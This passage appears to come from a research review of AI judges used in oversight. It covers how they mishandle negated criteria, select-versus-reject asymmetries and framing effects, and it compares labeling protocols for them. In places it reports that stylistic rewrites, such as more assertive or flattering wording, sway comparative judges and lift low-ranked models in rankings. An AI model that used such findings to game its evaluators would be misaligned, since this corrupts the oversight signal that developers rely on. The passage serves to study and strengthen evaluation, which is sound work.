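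In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had ended with a summary, but judged that the counselor had violated the Korean rule against ending without one. The model had understood the dialogue but reversed the rule, much as a person asked to reject an option may accidentally name the one they prefer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested an older and smaller judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, which made many more mistakes. When the researchers reversed the criterion for a medical answer, the judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. Negation can't be the only problem, because the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when they kept the criterion and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. An AI model wrote the reversed criteria and the pairs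 of answers, and some may not have been true opposites.

### Why a negation can fail

A judge that overlooks a negation might not have processed it, or might have processed it too weakly to change the answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be an acceptable answer to the second question.

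They counted how often eight models changed their answers after the negation, using only questions each model had originally answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 28.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3% and Gemma 3 27B, the best of the eight, in 62.6%. In the remaining cases, the models repeated an answer that the negation had made wrong.

These figures probably overstate how often a judge would miss a negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. It would have less reason to do that with a judge's instructions, because they are less odd.

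Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the open models. When a model succeeded, the negation weakened the parts that retrieve the original answer (Madrid) and strengthened those that promote the right kind of answer (a city) and a favorite alternative (such as Paris). When it failed, the same changes were smaller. In Gemma 3 12B, one component that helps retrieve the original answer normally directs about 37% of its attention to words such as "Spain". Under negation, this share fell to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only to 17.2% when it failed.

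Strengthening these changes artificially changed the model's answer in about 42% of the failures. Training it to respond more strongly to negation also helped. The rate at which it changed its answer rose from 58% to 97% on the type of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other types. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that negation consistently affected models' preferences between two answers, though they often still gave the wrong one.

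The models in Yoon's experiment repeated their original answer more often when they were confident in it, but Huang found that leans mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. If both patterns hold for judges, a lean should cause contradictions mainly about borderline answers, while a weak response to negation should also cause them about clearly good or bad ones.

### Separating the judgment from the verdict

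If an AI judge gives a wrong verdict after the question is reworded, it may have changed its assessment of the answer or expressed the same assessment wrongly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They call the model's internal assessment the *judgment* and its response the *verdict*.

In their main experiment, Jang and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge, then judged whether its own answer was correct. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave its verdict.

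The researchers asked the ordinary question, "Is the proposed answer correct?", and averaged the judge's activations separately for correct and incorrect answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *w*. They call how far an answer's activations lie along *w* the *readout*. The higher the readout, the more likely the answer is to be correct.

They then had the model judge the same answer under different instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Because the answer was the same, the difference reflected the instructions. Across many answers, these differences were concentrated in a small number of directions, typically about eight. Removing these directions from *w* gives

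$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^{\top})\,w$$

where the columns of *E* are the directions related to the instructions and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The score along this new direction is the *isolated judgment*. Finding *E* doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, although finding *w* does.

Jang and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones. For the verdict, the score is how strongly the model favors the response that means "correct".

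| Instruction | Verdict | Readout | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |

On average, the four changed instructions reduced the verdict's AUROC by 0.127 and the readout's by 0.129, but the isolated judgment's by only 0.024. When models judged whether a response was safe, the isolated judgment's AUROC under the negated question was 0.891, compared with 0.782 for the verdict.

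The readout and the verdict often failed in different cases. When Qwen 2.5 14B judged trivia answers, its verdict was as good under the negated question as under the ordinary one, but the readout fell to 0.174. The model had correctly switched its yeses and noes, and the readout apparently followed those words. Qwen 2.5 7B had the opposite problem, as its verdict fell from 0.838 to 0.432 while its isolated judgment was still 0.835.

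These results could mean only that the activations contain information about which answers are correct, not that the model's judgment stays the same under both questions. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the model's own ordinary verdicts instead of the correct answers. In cases where the model's verdict under the negated question contradicted its original one, the isolated judgment still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953.

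The contradiction also seems to arise late in the model's processing. Halfway through the model's layers, the readout was about equally accurate under the ordinary question (0.786) and the negated one (0.783). Nine tenths of the way through, its accuracy was 0.813 under the ordinary question but only 0.632 under the negated one.

A judge that gives contradictory verdicts may therefore still have a stable assessment of the answer. If so, training it to evaluate answers better could fail to remove the contradiction, because the error occurs when the judge converts its assessment into a yes or no. Claude Haiku 4.5's mistake about the counselor would fit this explanation, but it is a single case in a different model.

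A predictor can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Pushing the activations along *w* did change the verdicts, which suggests that this direction matters, but Jang and colleagues don't claim to have traced how the model turns a judgment into a verdict. They tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, which gave very short answers without reasoning first. They also asked about one answer at a time, so they haven't shown that a model's activations still contain the right preference when it names the wrong one of two answers as worse.

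## Whether AI judges inherit or amplify the human asymmetry

AI judges learn from human-written text and usually from human preferences, so they might share the human tendency to answer differently when selecting and rejecting. A judge *inherits* this asymmetry if changing the question shifts its verdicts in the same direction as people's on the same kind of options. It *amplifies* the asymmetry if its shift is also larger than people's on matched options.

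Whether AI judges inherit or amplify the human asymmetry depends on which human result they are compared with. For Parent B, the enriched option in Shafir's custody problem, the percentages of people choosing and rejecting it added up to 119% in 1993 but 93% in *Many Labs 2*. An AI judge with a total of 110% would match the direction of the first result and contradict the second. Goal-Reversed Prompting and the tests of opposite yes-or-no questions can't show whether judges inherit or amplify the asymmetry, because neither compared enriched options with impoverished ones or AI judges with people.

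### The custody problem in language models

The closest direct test is *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), which gave 14 of the 28 *Many Labs 2* studies to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model usually called GPT-3.5. The model answered each questionnaire about 1,000 times in separate runs, answering each multiple-choice question with a letter.

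GPT-3.5 awarded custody to the enriched parent in 95.8% of runs and denied it to the same parent in 100%. These rates add up to 195.8%, out of a maximum of 200%. The effect is in the same direction as Shafir's but far larger, and in the opposite direction to the one in *Many Labs 2*.

Park and colleagues discarded 183 of the 1,040 custody runs because the answers were unusable, far more than in any other study. The exclusions can't explain the result, because the total would still have been about 160% even if every discarded run had named the other parent.

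The order of the parents is a more serious problem, because GPT-3.5's answers can depend on the order of the options. In six of the 14 studies, Park and colleagues found what they call the "correct answer" effect, in which GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in at least 99% of runs to a question on which people disagree. For example, it described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the list of political positions, it described itself as strongly liberal in 99.3% of runs, so it was evidently choosing the last item on the list. In another study, it always chose a 1% chance of kissing a movie star over a 1% chance of $50 when the kiss was listed first, but only 54% of the time when the kiss was listed second.

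The custody denials were unanimous, so they met the 99% threshold too. But the researchers reversed the order only in the six studies they couldn't analyze as planned, and the custody study wasn't one of them. A model would also have a total near 200% if it named the same parent under both questions because of position or letter, or if it read "deny" as "award", since 95.8% under both questions adds up to about 192%.

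Two years later, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to four other models in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They collected 1,000 responses for each setup and varied the temperature. The table shows the effect sizes, which are negative where the result was opposite to Shafir's.

| Who answered | Effect size (*d*) | Enriched parent's total |
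|---|---|---|
| Princeton students, 1993 | 0.35 | 119% |
| *Many Labs 2* participants | −0.13 | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.11 | 195.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, four temperatures | −0.42 to −1.04 | Below 100% |
| Mistral 7B, two highest temperatures | −4.66 and −2.62 | Below 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B, temperature 1.0 | −0.16 | Below 100% |
| GPT-4o | No reliable estimate | Unclear |

GPT-4o's answers varied too little at the two lower temperatures to estimate an effect size. At the highest temperature tested, the estimated effect was very large but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.79).

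The sizes of the other effects shouldn't be taken literally either. Saynova and colleagues found that uniform answers inflate them, and one effect in another study reached 21.6, far above anything in *Many Labs 2*. The direction of the effects is more informative, but it has the same weakness as GPT-3.5's result, because Saynova and colleagues don't report reversing the order of the parents. The enriched parent's total would be 200% if a model always named that parent and 0% if it always named the average one. GPT-3.5's large positive effect and Mistral's large negative effect could therefore both come from naming the same parent regardless of the question.

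Saynova and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could predict which studies would replicate. Since Shafir's custody result had failed to replicate in *Many Labs 2*, a model that didn't reproduce it was counted as correct. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a model could be counted as correct by always answering "Parent A".

These experiments don't establish that language models inherit the human asymmetry. No one appears to have published a select-reject test with enriched and impoverished options on a model released in 2026.

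### More bias or less noise?

Even if GPT-3.5's answers did reflect its view of the parents, a total of 195.8% wouldn't prove that its bias was larger than people's, because the same bias can produce a much larger total when a model answers more consistently.

Suppose two options are equally attractive, but the enriched one gains 0.4 points when people are asked to select and loses 0.4 points when they are asked to reject. If choices follow the logistic function, about 60% of people select it and 60% reject it, for a total of 120%. Now suppose a judge has the same bias but a tenth as much random variation, which is equivalent to multiplying both shifts by ten. It selects the enriched option 98% of the time and rejects it equally often, for a total of 196%.

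A better measure is how much the enriched option's quality has to change to cancel the bias. A researcher could make its flaw gradually more serious until the judge names each option half the time, first when selecting and then when rejecting. In the example, the two quality levels at which this happens are 0.8 points apart for both the people and the judge. Randomness affects how sharply the judge's answers change around each level, but it doesn't move the levels. Accentuation doesn't move them either, because it multiplies one option's lead over the other, and that lead is zero at both levels.

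Rating scales offer another check, since they let a judge express a slight preference. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, a study of whether models judge people's character from their faces, reports a larger bias in GPT-4o than in people for judgments of competence. The difference remained when the researchers replaced forced choices with nine-point ratings. That makes amplification more credible for this bias, though it doesn't show whether models amplify the asymmetry between selecting and rejecting.

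According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, often with larger effects than in the original studies. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the originals had found none. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Accentuation predicts an interaction, because the question's effect on an option depends on whether that option is ahead. A model could therefore reproduce the 1993 totals but not the reversal that accentuation predicts for unattractive enriched options.

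### Moral dilemmas and risky choices

Researchers have compared models with people more carefully on other biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examines omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, and a tendency to favor either the word "yes" or the word "no". Dolan (2025) describes the four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

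In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a chatbot version of Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Both biases persisted in a second study, which used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, which used everyday conflicts from the online forum Reddit.

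Models may plausibly have amplified omission bias, because people often have it too. But the human participants didn't show the bias toward "no", so models can't have inherited or amplified that bias from people like them.

Neither bias could directly produce Shafir's effect, because a judge that must name one of two answers can't choose to do nothing or answer "no". These studies show that a model's response to wording can differ greatly from people's, but not what the model will do when asked which answer is worse.

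*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) compared six models with 198 students at Penn State. Each of four scenarios put 600 units at risk, such as people in a disease outbreak or hectares threatened by wildfire. The safe option would save a third of them for certain, and the risky option would save either all or none. The descriptions emphasized either what the options would save or what they would lose.

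Participants could first read cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The *framing gap* is the share who choose the safe option when the description mentions gains, minus the share who choose it when the description mentions losses.

| Who chose | Gap with no cards | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o | 41 points | 6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 points | 66 points |
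| GPT-4.1 | 62 points | 4 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 points | 10 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 points | 32 points |

The students' gap was 19 points when they decided after opening at most one card. Every model had a larger gap without cards, but several differences in design make the comparison unreliable.

The models saw every scenario in both wordings, but the students saw the outbreak and a reserve fund only as gains, then a storm and a wildfire only as losses. The students' 19-point difference could therefore partly reflect how they felt about the topics, or a change in their answers as they went along. Students also decided how many cards to open, so those who opened few may have differed from the rest. The students read each card before choosing another, while the models had to name their cards in advance.

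The comparison with humans also depends on which study is used. When LeBoeuf and Shafir gave the disease problem to Princeton students in 2003, the gap was 40 points, almost the same as GPT-4o's and larger than Gemini's.

Most of the details on the cards counted against the risky option, so reading them may also have led the models to choose the safe one more often for reasons unrelated to wording. Even so, GPT-4.1's gap almost disappeared with four cards and GPT-4o mini's grew slightly, which suggests that a model's sensitivity to framing isn't fixed.

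Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a large wording effect in AI models but did not test people. They had 82 models play a voting game in which players who pick option A survive, and those who pick B die if too few others also pick it. The models picked B in 4.3% of trials under one wording and 68.8% under another. The first wording stated that A guarantees survival, whereas the second left the reader to work this out. People might also respond strongly to that difference.

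All six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 models on risky choices and found that gain-loss wording affected the choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models' choices satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice more often when the models reasoned. Its tests covered principles such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), but not procedure invariance.

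Tak and colleagues also found that models can show some human biases without showing others. The small reasoning model they studied most closely, Qwen3 4B, showed little of people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. People usually ask for more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it (the *endowment effect*), but the model did the opposite. Giving up and acquiring are similar to rejecting and selecting, so these results are a reason not to assume that AI judges inherit the human asymmetry.

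### Where an asymmetry could come from

A model might learn the asymmetry from ordinary human text. People mostly describe a restaurant's strengths when they recommend it and its weaknesses when they warn others away. A model trained to predict such text could learn to connect choosing with strengths and rejecting with weaknesses, as compatibility requires. If so, the effect should already exist in a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but isn't yet a chatbot.

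The training data also contain discussions of Shafir's experiments. A model might name Parent B under both questions only because it has read that people do. Such memorization would produce the effect only on published problems, so a test of inheritance needs unpublished options.

Preference training is another possible source of the asymmetry. If human labelers give strengths more weight when asked for the better answer, a judge trained on their verdicts may learn to overvalue strengths. But that alone would affect its answers to both questions. To create an asymmetry, training would also have to teach the judge to weigh features differently when asked for the worse answer, and most preference data contain no examples of that question.

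The clearest evidence that AI judges inherit the asymmetry from human labels would come from training three copies of one pretrained model. The first would learn from people asked to pick the better answer, the second from people asked to pick the worse, and the third from both groups, with the question included in each example. If the asymmetry is inherited, the third copy's verdicts should change with the question, as the labelers' do, and the first two copies should develop different preferences.

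The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, at least in Llama. It doesn't show which part of that training was responsible, because developers train chatbots both to follow instructions and to produce answers people like.

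A judge could also reproduce the human pattern without having learned it from people. If it sometimes overlooks the word "worse", its totals will differ from 100% in the same way as the totals of people who misread "reject". This would still count as inheritance under the definition above if people's totals moved in the same direction, but the remedy would be to train the judge on reversed questions rather than on different preference data.

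It's also unclear whether newer models would show the human asymmetry more strongly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* reports that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If that applies to judging, a strong judge might be consistent about which proof is correct but inconsistent about which poem is better.

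### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use the kind of material that AI judges compare in practice. Researchers could take 200 new prompts and write one plain answer and three versions of an enriched answer to each. The three versions would have the same strengths but increasingly serious flaws, so that the first is better than the plain answer, the second about equal to it, and the third worse. People who take no further part in the experiment would rate each answer separately to check this ranking.

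Each judge would see every pair under both questions and with the answers in both orders, with each request repeated five times in separate sessions. This would produce 12,000 verdicts per judge, about as many as Chandramouli and Gernand collected from six models combined.

Two more sets of pairs would help separate the explanations. In *equally varied* pairs, both answers mix strengths and weaknesses in similar ways, but one has slightly more strengths and slightly fewer weaknesses. In *obvious* pairs, one answer is plainly right and the other plainly wrong.

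The table shows what four explanations predict. The numbers are illustrative, chosen so that all four give the same total when the enriched answer is better. Compatibility raises the enriched answer's lead by 0.4 points in selection and lowers it by 0.4 in rejection. Accentuation doubles every lead in selection. Random errors reverse 30% of rejections, and misread negation reverses the verdict on the same 30% of pairs every time.

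| Pair and measure | Compatibility | Accentuation | Random error | Misread negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched answer better: its total | 115% | 115% | 115% | 115% |
| Answers equal: enriched answer's total | 120% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Enriched answer worse: its total | 115% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Equally varied pair: better answer's total | 100% | 115% | 115% | 115% |
| Obvious pair: right answer's total | 100% | 100% | 130% | 130% |
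| Obvious pair: repeated rejections that disagree | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

If the enriched answer is always the better one, the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. Making it equal or worse separates compatibility from the other three. Pairs with an obvious winner then separate accentuation from mistakes, because a large lead produces nearly unanimous verdicts whether or not selecting doubles it. Repeated runs separate random errors from misreading if the judge misreads the same pairs each time. If the misreadings vary, the researchers would have to look for them in the judge's written reasons.

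Real judges will probably combine several of these effects, so the researchers should also estimate how much each strength and weakness counts under each question. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses this kind of model for price and quality, with weights that depend on the setting. A fancy jar of jam, for example, should appeal more in a farm store than in a convenience store. In the experiment on judges, selecting would raise both weights under accentuation, but only the weight on strengths under compatibility.

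Presenting the answers in both orders keeps position bias from distorting the averages. The researchers should still report the two orders separately, because a judge that always names the first answer would average exactly 100%.

Tests of AI judges should also vary the option labels. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices. Running each judge with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning reduces the asymmetry, as it seems to do for gain-loss framing.

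Repeated runs shouldn't count as separate participants. A thousand answers from GPT-3.5 about one custody case reveal little about any other case, so the relevant sample size is the number of pairs. If the difference between a judge's answers to the two questions had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across pairs, 200 pairs would give a total with a standard error of about 3 points. That is precise enough to detect the 15-point departures in the table.

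Finally, human labelers would have to judge the same pairs, with each person answering only one of the two questions. With 400 people per question at each of the three levels of attractiveness, or 2,400 in all, the standard error of each total would be about 3.5 points. A judge would inherit the asymmetry if its totals departed from 100% in the same direction as people's at each level. Under compatibility, it would amplify the asymmetry if canceling the effect of the question took a larger change in the enriched answer's quality than it did for people. Under accentuation, it would do so if selecting multiplied a lead more than it did for people. If people's totals for chatbot answers were close to 100%, judges would have no human asymmetry to inherit, and any departure in their totals would need another explanation.

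## How to word comparison questions for oversight

Developers have to write their labeling instructions now, although nobody has tested which wording works best. No published study appears to have tested whether any of the usual protocols corrects the difference between selecting and rejecting. Researchers have tested some of them for other purposes, and the rest of the advice is inferred from how each protocol works.

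| Protocol | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed frame | Labels never differ because the frame changed | Any bias of that frame | The reject frame, on three older AI judges |
| Frames randomized across pairs | Shows the frame's average effect | Which verdicts the frame changed | Nothing directly |
| Both frames on every pair | Flags verdicts that depend on the frame | Errors common to both frames | Similar checks with answer order and rubrics |
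| Strengths and weaknesses listed first | Brings neglected features to mind | How much each feature counts | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
| A separate question for each criterion | The developer sets the weights | Which criteria and weights are right | Consistency and accuracy |
| Scoring each answer alone | There is no better-or-worse question to word | Small differences, which often end in ties | Accuracy, reliability and resistance to style |
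| Naming the best and worst of several | Collects both kinds of verdict | The influence of the other answers | Reliability, mostly for words and phrases |

### One frame or both

Always asking the same question requires nothing extra and keeps labels comparable. But if that question favors impressive answers with serious flaws, every label will share that bias, and collecting more labels won't reveal it. The rest of the wording has to stay fixed too. In a small test with ten questions, Yagubyan restructured the prompt for two judges without changing its meaning, and their most common verdict changed in 25% of cases.

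A developer could instead ask for the better answer in a random half of the pairs and the worse answer in the other half. Each pair still needs only one verdict, and comparing the halves shows how the question affects verdicts on average. This design leads to more mistakes, at least among people, who misread the reject question far more often in Chen's experiments. Giving each labeler only one of the two questions should avoid some further mistakes. The developer also has to record which question produced each label, to avoid training a reward model on an unmarked mixture of the two.

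To find out whether a particular verdict would have changed with the other question, the developer has to ask both questions about the same pair and send contradictions to a reviewer. Randomizing which question is asked can't show this.

### What agreement between the frames is worth

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time under each question, and its errors under one are unrelated to its errors under the other. Out of 100 pairs, it is right both times on 64 and wrong both times on 4. The two verdicts agree on those 68 pairs, and are right on 94% of them. The other 32 pairs go to the reviewer.

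If the errors are correlated, agreement means less. For accuracy *a* and a correlation *ρ* between the errors,

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2 + 2\rho\,a(1-a)$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)}{P(\text{agree})}$$

With 80% accuracy, this gives the following results.

| Correlation of errors | Frames agree | Agreed verdicts that are right | Pairs with an unnoticed error |
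|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

In the last row, the second question doubles the cost and catches nothing.

Unrelated errors are unlikely, partly because some pairs are harder than others. A judge that is right 95% of the time on two thirds of the pairs and guesses on the rest has an overall accuracy of 80%. Even if its errors on any given pair are independent, only 89% of the verdicts on which its two answers agree are right, because it sometimes guesses wrong twice.

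Different models share many errors as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors. One model's answers to two versions of a question probably share even more errors.

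Asking a judge both which answer is better and which is worse is well suited to catching errors caused by the frame. If each question pushes the judge to pick the enriched answer, its two verdicts will tend to conflict. This check won't catch a judge that prefers long answers under both questions.

Having a person review the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself can be worthwhile. If the judge's errors on the two questions are unrelated and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, about 93 of the 100 final verdicts are right, compared with 83 if the reviewer gets 32 random pairs instead. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the reviewer sees only 19 pairs, and the figures are 88 and 82. The 93 and 88 are optimistic, because the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself are probably harder for people too.

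A second frame also has to do better than repeating the first question, which takes the same effort and catches random slips. No one appears to have published that comparison. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It ranks the verdicts of AI panels by risk, using a score that combines the panel's uncertainty, conflicts between individual judges and the rest, and, where available, sensitivity to changes such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric (a set of written judging criteria). On a large set of chatbot comparisons, 34% of the panel's verdicts disagreed with the reference labels. Among the half that the method ranked safest, 19.5% did. Simpler measures of uncertainty lowered the rate to between 22% and 25%, so most of the benefit didn't require the full method.

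### Auditing the wording

A developer who doesn't want to pay for two verdicts on every pair can run a one-time audit. One group of labelers or set of AI sessions names the better answer, another names the worse, and the developer checks whether the enriched answers' choose-plus-reject total differs from 100%. For an 80% chance of detecting a departure of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each frame needs about

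$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.9}{\delta^2}$$

judgments. The 0.5 comes from adding the variances of two evenly split groups, 0.25 each.

| Departure from 100% | Independent judgments per frame |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 15 points | 175 |
| 20 points | 100 |

An effect as large as the one in Shafir's custody problem takes few judgments to detect, but a 5-point effect takes more than 3,000 across the two frames.

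These numbers hold only if the judgments are independent. If each labeler judges 20 pairs and one person's answers correlate at just 0.05, the developer needs nearly twice as many judgments. An AI judge's repeated verdicts on the same pair aren't independent either.

Judging the same pairs in both frames can reduce the number. With separate pairs, some of the difference between the groups arises because one group happens to get better enriched answers. With the same pairs, that variation cancels. Each pair counts as +1 if the judge names the enriched answer under both questions, −1 if it names the plain answer under both, and 0 if its verdicts are consistent. If a share *c* of pairs produces contradictions, the number of pairs needed is about

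$$n = \frac{7.85\,(c - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If 20% of pairs produce contradictions, detecting a 5-point departure takes about 620 pairs, or 1,240 verdicts instead of 3,140. If the verdicts are so noisy that half the pairs produce contradictions, there is almost no saving. AI judges should answer the two questions in separate sessions. People may remember their first answer, so it is safer to give the two questions to different labelers, though this usually saves fewer verdicts.

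The audit also has to show each answer first equally often under both questions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that an AI system's answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them first than when it saw them second. If the enriched answer always came first, and the judge was equally inclined to name the first answer as worse, the rates at which it was named better and worse would total 108.6% in an otherwise even contest. The 8.6-point excess is larger than the 5-point effect the audit is supposed to detect. A fixed correction wouldn't work, because the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them. Only about 16% of the papers Anand audited controlled for order.

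The wording may still be harmful when the total is near 100%, because accentuation can raise the total for some enriched answers and lower it for others. The developer should test enriched answers that are better than their rivals separately from those that are worse, using the full sample size for each group.

### Scoring each answer alone

Scoring one answer at a time avoids asking a judge which of two is better or worse. Some evidence from humans suggests that this helps. In the 2021 replication of Shafir's problems, which question participants were asked hardly affected their ratings. However, they gave those ratings after choosing, and a scale can have its own wording problems. For example, "how safe?" and "how harmful?" may not produce mirror-image scores.

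The best evidence for having AI judges score answers rather than compare them comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. A model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual content. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when judges compared the two again, but overtook the other only 9% of the time when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

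Stability alone isn't much of a recommendation, because a judge that gives everything the same score would never change its preference. On pairs that followed formatting instructions equally well, scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time, although ties were allowed. But scoring was more than just insensitive. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer broke some of the instructions, and making that answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons but barely affected that of scores.

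The study tested four open-weight judges from 2024 but didn't report how often verdicts would have changed after a rerun or a neutral rewrite, so some of the 35% may be ordinary variation.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better method depends on the answers being judged. They used ordinary chatbot answers and misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the user's instruction. The table shows how often AI judges agreed with people.

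| Judge | Ordinary, scored | Ordinary, compared | Misleading, scored | Misleading, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

The ordinary pairs could end in ties, which may have affected the two methods differently. But comparisons also scored higher on another set of ordinary pairs without ties. For GPT-4o, the scores were 93.9% and 90.2%.

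Newer results show that judges can be less accurate when they score answers than when they compare them. *PersEvalBench* (2026) asked five judges which of two answers made more appropriate use of what a chatbot knew about its user. When the judges compared the answers, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. When they scored the answers, they rated the right one higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%, so they favored the wrong one in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of scoring to about 81%, still well below 89%.

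Anand reached a similar conclusion about ranking AI systems. Reliability here means how closely different judges would agree on the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unlimited test questions, the reliability of one current judge's scores under a generic rubric would reach only 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark. For comparisons, the limit was about 0.99, though this came from only 11 systems. A reliable ranking can still be wrong, because the judges might all favor an assertive tone.

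These findings are compatible because comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to differences between them, whether or not those differences matter. This sensitivity is useful for ordinary answers of similar quality, but riskier when a chatbot is learning from the judge's verdicts, because training rewards any style that wins. For example, when Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, the models moved well up a ranking based on comparisons.

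Human labelers may have the opposite weakness to AI judges. *Peering Through Preferences* reports that human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred more accurate ones when comparing two answers. Advice based on AI judges may therefore not suit human labelers.

Combining labels from scores with labels from comparisons is risky because the two can conflict. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23% of pairs. This fell to 15% when they used a finer scale and averaged over the model's likely scores. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of difficult ones. Ties cause some of these conflicts, since two equal scores disagree with any comparison that picks a winner.

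Best-worst questions instead show the judge more answers at once. They collect both kinds of verdict, provided the developer keeps the "best" and "worst" counts separate. But how two answers rank against each other can depend on what else is in the set. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one answer, the order of the other two changed in 7% to 17% of cases. Some of these changes may again be random variation.

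### Reasons, criteria and rubrics

Asking for each answer's strengths and weaknesses before the verdict seems unlikely to be a reliable remedy for compatibility in AI judges, even though it makes them consider both. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs for which the judge had explained the strengths and weaknesses of both answers. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it went on to prefer, but evidently hadn't given it enough weight.

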